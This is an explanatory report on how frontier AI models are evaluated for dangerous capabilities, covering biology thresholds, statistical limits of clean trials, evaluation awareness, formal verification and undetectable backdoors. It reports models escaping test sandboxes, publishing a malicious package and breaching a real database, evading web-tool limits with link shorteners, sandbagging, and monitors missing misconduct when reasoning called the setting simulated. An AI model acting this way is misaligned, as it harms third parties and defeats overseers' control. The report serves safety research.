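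### Turning the evidence into a decision

Anthropic has largely stopped debating whether its leading models cross the CB-1 threshold. It has applied the stricter protections to them since Claude Opus 4, and later models are more capable, so there would be little point in trying to show that they fall short. Anthropic says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place.

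The CB-2 decision is still open, and it depends mostly on people's judgements. Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

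Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against a crop disease caused by an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

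Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, even though this looks like evidence that the model can stand in for a specialist. It cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and errors that only an expert would catch. In the crop exercise, for instance, specialists noticed a conflict between several resistance genes, which the model had not flagged. Anthropic reasons that the model has not replaced the expert if a team still needs one to check its work.

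Three weeks later, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The company found that the new model differed only modestly and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It therefore treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and released it with the same expanded biology safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

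The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was more striking. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of another planning exercise, part of which concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants across two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again decided the model fell short of CB-2.

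The decision is defensible, since saving an expert two or three weeks is different from making the expert unnecessary. But the most measurable result had little influence on it. The estimate of time saved rose by almost 80% without changing the decision, which depended on feasibility and judgement. The teams also reported significant trouble with the products and tools around the model, which may explain some of the low feasibility. Better software might have produced better plans from the same weights.

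MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision from the public evidence and noted that it depended on tests that take a lot of human work. Small panels can disagree, as the chemists did, and Anthropic cannot easily repeat the exercises for every version of a model. Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

Anthropic relies mainly on safeguards for its margin for error. It judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. It therefore restricted access to advanced biology, and has kept similar restrictions for the model's successors. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same split between Fable and Mythos in November. If the CB-2 verdict is slightly wrong, these restrictions limit the damage as long as they hold.

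### Cyberattacks and AI research

Tests of hacking ability need fewer stand-ins. A developer can put a copy of real software on an isolated machine, ask the model to break into it, and check whether the attack works. *Overview*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of attacks on the Firefox web browser. Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of such results, although its safety framework did not require the restriction.

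By September, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test it published. It saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack, but temporarily made its filters stricter than usual to leave a wider safety margin.

Realistic tests are risky because a model that is good at breaking into software may also escape the test environment. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its isolated environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

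AI research is also a concern because a model that could do the work of a large research team might speed up AI or weapons development too quickly for anyone to prepare. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress and whether the model came close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It answered no to both, though its later handling of this threshold is in dispute.

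Outside evaluators also test models' ability to do AI research. METR (2026) gave Opus 5.5 five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Research also involves deciding what is worth doing, which is harder to score. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue in an open-ended project.

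### How long an evaluation takes and what it costs

METR had ten business days of access to each of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR did the work without pay and described its assessments as preliminary.

The cost of a test depends mostly on how much human work it requires. If a model writes 10,000 tokens for each of 322 virology questions, it produces about 3.2 million tokens. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens of output from Mythos 5.2, so one run of the test costs about $130. In the laboratory trial, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay would exceed $450,000, not including the laboratory, materials or staff.

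Time is the harder constraint. The trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. If Anthropic had started an eight-week trial of Mythos 5.1 on the day of its release, Opus 5.5 would have come out three weeks into the trial.

Developers therefore run the slow tests on only some models and judge others by comparison. Anthropic says it may skip trials with people for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is sensible for any single model but riskier over a long series, because each model can be only modestly better than the last while the latest is far better than the last one tested thoroughly.

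### When the model passes every test

A dangerous-capability test is most informative when the model fails it. If a model cannot do an easier task that the dangerous one requires, the developer can be fairly confident that it cannot do the dangerous one either. If the model passes, the developer can no longer draw that conclusion. A test is saturated when models score too well for it to measure how capable they are, and a set of saturated tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

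Tests in several areas have already become less informative because models do so well on them. Mythos Preview solved 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so Cybench can't distinguish it from a better hacker. Models can still improve on the VCT, a virology test, but they long ago passed the expert average, which Anthropic had chosen as the notable level. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve.

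Passing every test for dangerous capabilities doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. When Anthropic tested the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on covert influence campaigns, the model scored within the range the company associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of real people.

METR said it would need more hard tests to find the limit of Mythos 5 by testing alone, but these take time to build, and new models may soon pass them too. METR also looked at the trend across earlier models and, with some extra information from Anthropic, concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly where it would have expected. A trend stops being useful when a model departs from it, which is when a developer most needs a warning. *Section 2*, from the same set of notes as *Overview*, describes how Anthropic's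 finding of low risk for Mythos Preview involved judgement calls because the model had saturated so many tests.

A developer can also assume that the model has the capability, as Anthropic does for CB-1. This requires no new test, but it blocks some legitimate researchers and works only while the developer has safeguards strong enough for the assumed capability.

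## What a test result can and cannot show

When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the developer learns that the model can do it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability or the developer may not have managed to bring it out, and the score alone does not show which. For example, GPT-3's low arithmetic scores looked like a lack of ability until researchers tried step-by-step prompting. A failure is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the developer has tried harder to bring it out.

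Successful results also need checking. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may cheat in a capability test by exploiting its knowledge that the task is a test. A developer can usually tell whether the model cheated by reading the record of the attempt. The record of a failed attempt is less helpful, because it does not show what the model would have done with a better prompt or tool.

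Developers leave a safety margin for this reason, but its size is partly a guess because nobody knows how much the next new technique will raise scores. A developer that considers a model dangerous if it completes 60% of a set of tasks might apply safeguards at 30%. That margin would be enough for a technique that doubles the score, but not for one like step-by-step prompting, which more than quadrupled GPT-3's arithmetic score.

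Tests of propensity have the same asymmetry. One harmful act proves that a model sometimes acts harmfully, but a thousand harmless runs do not prove that it never does. Those runs do make it easy to calculate a likely upper limit on how often it acts harmfully.

### What clean trials rule out

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that *n* independent trials produce no harmful answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After such a result, statisticians by convention rule out any value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, this is very close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

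If a model gives no harmful answers in 10,000 trials, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.03%. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could therefore give 30,000 harmful answers a day without contradicting the test. The true number might be zero, but 10,000 trials are too few to tell.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Daily failures still possible at 100 million requests |
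|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, as in the first rows of the table. It also notes that deployed models process billions of queries a day, so 100 million is a modest figure.

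The bound holds only if the trials are independent, the grader recognises every harmful answer, and the model, its safeguards and the mix of requests are the same in use as in the test. If a developer makes 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 templates, and all versions of a template tend to get the same response, the test may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would raise the bound back to about 3%. A grader that misses half of the harmful answers doubles the bound to 6/*n*.

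The mix of requests can make the result look better as well as worse. Very few people ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen. If all 10,000 trials were requests for such help, the bound applies only to requests of that kind. If these make up one request in 100,000, there would be 1,000 a day, and the result would be consistent with up to about two failures a week instead of 30,000 a day. For a biological weapon, two a week could still be far too many.

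Even that figure holds only if people who want dangerous help ask for it at random, as in the test. In practice they reword a refused request, keep what works and pass it on. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. The 3/*n* bound is not useful for a user like this, because each attempt depends on the last and the user is looking for the prompts that a random sample would miss.

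Developers therefore pay people to search for failures. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a bounty programme in which hundreds of participants look for ways around its safeguards. Anthropic also set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much against its chemical and biological filters as all the participants combined, and it recorded the goal as met in October 2026. A skilled search that finds nothing is much better evidence than the same number of random requests, but no formula converts it into a failure rate, because its value depends on how the searchers compare with future attackers.

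Drug trials have the same limit. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular serious reaction, the reaction could still affect one patient in 1,000. Regulators approve drugs on this kind of evidence and then collect reports from doctors, who sometimes discover dangers that the trials were too small to detect. So it would be unreasonable to reject a model merely because the evidence for its safety is statistical. The comparison is weaker for the consequences of a rare failure, because a drug reaction harms the patient who took the drug, whereas one answer from a model to the wrong person could contribute to the deaths of many others.

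### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A clean test result does not distinguish a query that nearly produced a harmful answer from one that came nowhere near it. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this difference by measuring the probability that each query would produce a given harmful output, which they call its elicitation probability. This can be estimated by sending the same query many times and counting how often the output appears. Calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence takes less computation. Many queries that look completely ineffective have a small but real chance of working.

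Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the worst query among 100,000 will usually be worse than the worst among 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then approximately

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

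For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% each have a probability above 10^−6 of producing the harmful output, and the top 0.1% have a probability above 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when queries are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.67 for the top 0.01% and −1.78 for the top 0.001%. The developer should then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the harmful output about 1.7% of the time, even though the test probably contained no query that would produce it as often as once in a thousand attempts.

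The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had one model generate up to 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from a small sample and compared them with the results from a larger one. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query were that close.

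A forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries and not just the most dangerous ones, did so 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance, a measure closer to what an attacker would want. They predicted whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts, and were right 75% of the time.

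A developer could use such forecasts as a warning. A forecast of 1%, when the true figure may be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, is precise enough to justify more work on the safeguards but not to certify that they are adequate. Developers can also learn little from the method about determined attackers, because Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the larger sample from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's responses. They studied the models of 2024, and their largest samples were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of requests would extend the pattern well beyond the range they checked.

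### Models that recognise a test

Both the 3/*n* bound and the forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption is doubtful if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when someone is testing it.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by showing a model transcripts of conversations and asking which came from tests and which from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best result in the Needham study was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acted as an agent. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1.

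Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. None of the models is among the leaders at the end of 2026, so current models may well do better.

Small differences between these scores mean little, because a model's score fell by as much as 0.08 when it was asked the questions that worked best for another model. The source of the real conversations also mattered, since every model judged those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. A researcher who mixed conversations from different companies' models could get the ranking wrong for that reason alone.

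Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably overstates how often it would wonder about this unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, provided the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Researchers can instead count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic saw this rate rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. This count gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Li and colleagues note, citing Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview.

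There is also evidence that awareness affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including some in Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers altered that activity themselves.

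A model may behave better in a test because it thinks someone is assessing it, so a clean result is less reassuring. It may also behave worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences, which makes a bad result less alarming. Models can underperform on purpose in capability tests, so a model with a low score may still have the ability being tested.

Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish awareness scores, which measure how well a model can recognise a test, alongside their safety results. The scores would help readers decide how much weight to give a clean result, but would not correct it, because a model that recognises a test does not necessarily act differently.

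### The argument that some agents cannot be tested safely

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued that no test could provide a sound basis for permitting some future systems. They were concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose actions according to how well they serve a goal over a long period. Such an agent would have a reason to deceive people and escape their control if people might otherwise stop it from achieving its goal.

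Suppose a developer wants to test whether an agent would escape control if it could. If the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape, the agent may take it, so the test is unsafe. If the test doesn't, a sufficiently capable agent may realise this and behave well until it has a real opportunity, so the test is uninformative. Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

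The argument depends on contained tests not being realistic enough to deceive the agent. An agent that tried to hide its intentions would have to recognise nearly every test. If it recognised 99% of them and misbehaved whenever it missed one, a developer who ran 100 independent tests would have a 63% chance of catching it. By this standard, the best score that Li and colleagues found, 0.89, leaves plenty of room for informative tests.

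But a cautious agent could pass tests without being able to recognise them reliably. It could behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, and wait for an opportunity too dangerous for any developer to stage as a test. The developer would see good behaviour in every test and in most real use. Cohen and colleagues' argument is hard to answer for an agent with that much patience and foresight. It is uncertain whether developers are close to building such an agent, and whether they would know if they were.

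### What happened when tests reached the real world

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems during tests. It also reported that, in Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

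In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents, each in a hacking exercise whose instructions stated that the model had no internet access. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public site for sharing Python code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

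The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience in a test where it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A small test is enough to detect behaviour this common. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such actions in 43 runs would have been about one in 24,000.

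These events are good evidence that realistic tests can be unsafe, but more mixed evidence that contained tests are uninformative. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and the company calls building evaluations that reliably catch every failure "an unsolved problem". Yet it found no sign that the models had been hiding anything or pursuing goals of their own. It had just never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model treated the real internet as a simulation, which is the opposite of the mistake that Cohen and colleagues feared.

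It is unclear how far Mythos 5 believed it was in a test. In July, Anthropic took the model's written reasoning at face value and attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun the model from various points in the incident with stronger evidence that the setting was real. The model mostly continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A developer that asks only whether a model thought it was in a test may therefore misjudge how the model would behave if it knew it was not.

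Anthropic then recreated the PyPI incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. So contained tests can reveal differences between models once a developer knows what to look for. But the two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic does not know whether they would have done the same on the real internet.

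Another of its simulations was based on an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in an incident involving OpenAI. None of eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs, which shows that the test can detect a model with this tendency. This makes the clean results more convincing, but the 3/*n* bound still applies to them. Anthropic's uncertainty range for the 38% figure is what one would expect from about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true rate of attack could be as high as 6%.

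The incidents also show how misleading an average failure rate can be. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, it found no cases as severe beyond the seven runs it already knew about, a rate of about one in 69 million. A random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly have contained none. But most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to do anything comparable. The behaviour was very common in one unusual situation, which the audits had not included.

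### Milder failures, and what they did to testing

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of case found in a wider search. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

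Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, observed that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it had reviewed or what share of runs was affected. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate how common the behaviour is or whether later models improve on it. Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as the earlier ones and found none. It found these cases only when it broadened the criteria.

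Anthropic gave some of the tests internet access so that it could grade Claude on real tasks. Rijo reports that the company has now switched off live access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. This is close to the choice that Cohen and colleagues described. The tests are safer, but they are less like the conditions in which customers use the model, and a model may recognise them more easily.

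In most of the cases the October report describes, Claude took a shortcut to finish its task. The report does not show that Claude was planning anything over a long period. It supports the conclusion that good behaviour in contained tests is not enough to justify giving a capable agent free access to real systems, but it does not support a ban on building such agents.

### Staged release and monitoring

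If tests before release cannot show whether a model is dangerous, a developer can keep collecting evidence after release while limiting the damage a failure could do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models to selected partners first, and slowing or pausing other work.

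A limited release can provide far more trials than a test. If partners send 100,000 requests a day for 30 days and the developer detects no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to one in a million. That is 300 times lower than the bound from 10,000 trials, but it would still allow 100 failures a day at 100 million daily requests. Vetted partners are also not a random sample of the public. They are especially unlikely to include the people who would try hardest to misuse the model, so a limited release is better at revealing accidents than at predicting attacks.

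Monitoring checks each request as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that checks whether a model is trying to probe or escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the true failure rate were at the 0.03% bound, a monitor that caught 99% of failures would reduce 30,000 failures a day to 300. But if it also wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, which limits how sensitive developers can make it.

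Anthropic checked how its monitors would have handled the summer's incidents. The new blocking system reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents the company studied in depth. Another safeguard, which reviews coding agents' actions, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the unreleased research model's.

The monitor that reviews transcripts after the event had the worst result. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The monitor was itself a Claude model, and a developer that multiplies the failure rates of model and monitor as if they were independent will underestimate how often both fail.

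## Why the inside of a model cannot yet be certified

Tests and monitors cover only the inputs that testers have tried or users have sent. A certificate based on a model's internals would cover every input in advance, much as an engineer's calculation covers every load up to a stated limit. To issue one, an inspector would need a precise specification of the forbidden behaviour, a procedure that checks the model against it, and a product that stays the same afterwards. Inspectors have none of these for any frontier model.

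### Specifying the forbidden behaviour

Engineers can currently verify only specifications that are statements about numbers. In one well-studied case, small neural networks advise an unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. A network receives five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and selects one of five advisories. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that prototypes of these networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. A computer can check this rule because "far enough" is a distance and the advisory depends on which of the network's five outputs is smallest.

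Nobody has translated "does not help anyone make a weapon" into a formal specification. It would have to classify every text the model might write as allowed or forbidden, yet the same paragraph about growing cells could help a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. A user can also split a dangerous question into many harmless ones. Whether a text helps someone depends on what that person could already do, which cannot be determined from the text. A model that refused every request would meet this requirement, so the specification would also have to state what help the model must still give.

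A developer could make the rule formal by using a second network as a judge and forbidding any output that the judge scores above 0.5. The certificate would then be only as reliable as the judge, which would also be a trained network whose behaviour nobody can fully specify.

Researchers who verify language systems use narrower substitutes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe one in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It is based partly on people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, which EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The researchers reword each question in many ways, and a language model converts every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then draw the smallest box that contains all the versions and check whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. This specification is exact, but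 it covers only wordings inside the box and does not check the conversion from words to numbers.

The laws on dangerous capabilities would need an inspector to certify that a model lacks an ability, which is harder still. The inspector would have to rule out every prompt, tool and course of further training that might bring the ability out.

### Proving a property of a very small network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated range. Katz and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input, *x*, two hidden nodes and one output. Each hidden node applies a ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first node computes max(0, *x*) and the second computes max(0, −*x*). In their version, the output is the first value minus the second, which always equals *x*.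 Adding the two values instead would give the absolute value of *x*.

Suppose that, in the version that adds, *x* can be anywhere between −1 and 1 and the output must never exceed 1.5. Testing a million values of *x* would leave infinitely many untested, so a verifier calculates with ranges instead. Each of the two hidden nodes is between 0 and 1, which puts their sum between 0 and 2. That range includes values above 1.5, so the check is inconclusive even though the network's output never exceeds the limit. The range is too wide because the calculation ignores that the two nodes cannot both be large at once.

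One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If *x* is at least 0, the second node is 0 and the output is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first node is 0 and the output is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves that the output never exceeds 1.

Another remedy is to bound each node with a straight line that keeps track of *x*. Between −1 and 1,

max(0, *x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and max(0, −*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2

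When the verifier adds the two lines, *x* cancels out and the output is at most 1, with no need to split. In larger networks the lines are often too loose to settle the question.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls splitting a complete method because, with enough time, it always produces a proof or a counterexample. Bounds alone are incomplete because they may leave the answer unknown. Neither method reports a false property as proved unless the software has a bug. Leading tools start with linear bounds and split only where they have to.

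People use these tools most often to certify local robustness. The certificate guarantees that a network that labels one image correctly will give the same label to every image within a small distance of it. In a typical benchmark, each colour value may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The guarantee does not cover a different image, or the same object photographed from another angle. A similar certificate for one prompt to a chatbot would leave nearly all other prompts uncovered.

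### How hard the check is, and how far it reaches

Verifying a network with *n* ReLU nodes can require checking up to 2^*n* cases. The aircraft networks have 300 such nodes each, so each could require about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues made the problem manageable by splitting a node into its two cases only when the search required it, so most nodes were never split.

They also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the problem has a solution. A fast verifier, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would therefore give a fast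 way to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP. Whether any such method exists is the open question known as P versus NP.

Many theorists assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Results that relied on the hypothesis lose their support, although they may still be true, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). So nobody can now cite the hypothesis to show that verifying a network must take exponential time in the worst case. The NP-completeness result still holds, because it depends on the translation from 3-SAT and not on how long 3-SAT takes to solve.

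The refutation is unlikely to make verification easier in practice. The new algorithm's running time is roughly 2 raised to the power *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). With logarithms to base 2 and constant factors ignored, that exponent is 1.06*n* when *n* is 300, which makes the algorithm slower than trying every assignment. The exponent is still 0.84*n* when *n* is a trillion. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the search method in practical 3-SAT solvers. At least one network verifier, NeuralSAT, uses an adaptation of that method.

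NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Their size is a more immediate obstacle. The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues ran in July 2026 included these networks, among others:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The label is right across rewordings of a sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advisory is right across ranges of position and speed |
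| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every colour value |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 |

These are challenges for the tools, so a network may be included even if no tool can verify it. The transformers are the most relevant to language models, which have the same basic design. The transformers' builders had to cut them to two or three layers so that the tools might be able to verify them, and these small versions label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with 400 billion parameters is about 2,900 times the size of VGGNet-16 and five million times the size of the larger transformer.

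Verifiers also run out of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights alone of one layer connecting 4,096 inputs to 262,144 nodes take about 4 gigabytes. They halved the peak memory on each processor by splitting the calculation between two, but this loosened the bounds in deeper networks. The bounds were off by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one, where they were useless for most proofs. Another way of splitting the work left the bounds unchanged but saved only 34% to 39% of peak memory.

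Language models are also hard to verify because they accept so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access might have to try all of them in the worst case. A verifier with the weights can reason about whole ranges of the model's internal values at once, but such a range seldom matches a meaningful set of texts. The paper proposes restricting the guarantee to inputs that a formal grammar can describe. That could work for a service that accepts requests in a fixed format, but it excludes ordinary conversation.

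### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Some problems would remain even with unlimited time to study large networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key ensure an application is approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

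One construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that prove who sent a message. The altered network checks whether certain digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if they do. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a bank with black-box access will never find an application on which the original and altered networks give different answers.

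The researchers also built backdoors that remain undetectable even with white-box access, though only for two simple kinds of network. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts from. Someone with all the weights and training data still cannot tell the altered network from an unaltered one, unless they can efficiently solve certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Those problems involve geometric grids called lattices and patterns hidden in random data.

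This result prevents certification as well as detection. If an efficient procedure certified honest networks of this kind as robust and never certified a backdoored one, an inspector could use it to tell the two apart, which the proof rules out. An efficient procedure that never certifies a backdoored network must therefore also fail to certify almost all the honest ones.

Nobody has proved the white-box result for large transformers. It concerns a company that sets out to deceive, so it does not imply that a developer trying to understand its own model must fail. It matters more for a regulator certifying a model from a company it does not trust. The regulator could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company followed the agreed training method. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. They also consider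 the problem much harder when the company contributes the expertise as well as the computers, as frontier developers do.

### A product that stays as certified

A developer can easily show that a model's weights have not changed by publishing a short digital fingerprint that anyone with a copy of the weights can check, but the weights are only part of the product.

Identical weights can give slightly different results on different machines because computers round numbers in different ways. Ladner and colleagues had to require a single version of the software that ran the networks, since a counterexample very close to the limit might be valid on one system and invalid on another. In a language model, a rounding difference can occasionally change one token, and every later token depends on that token.

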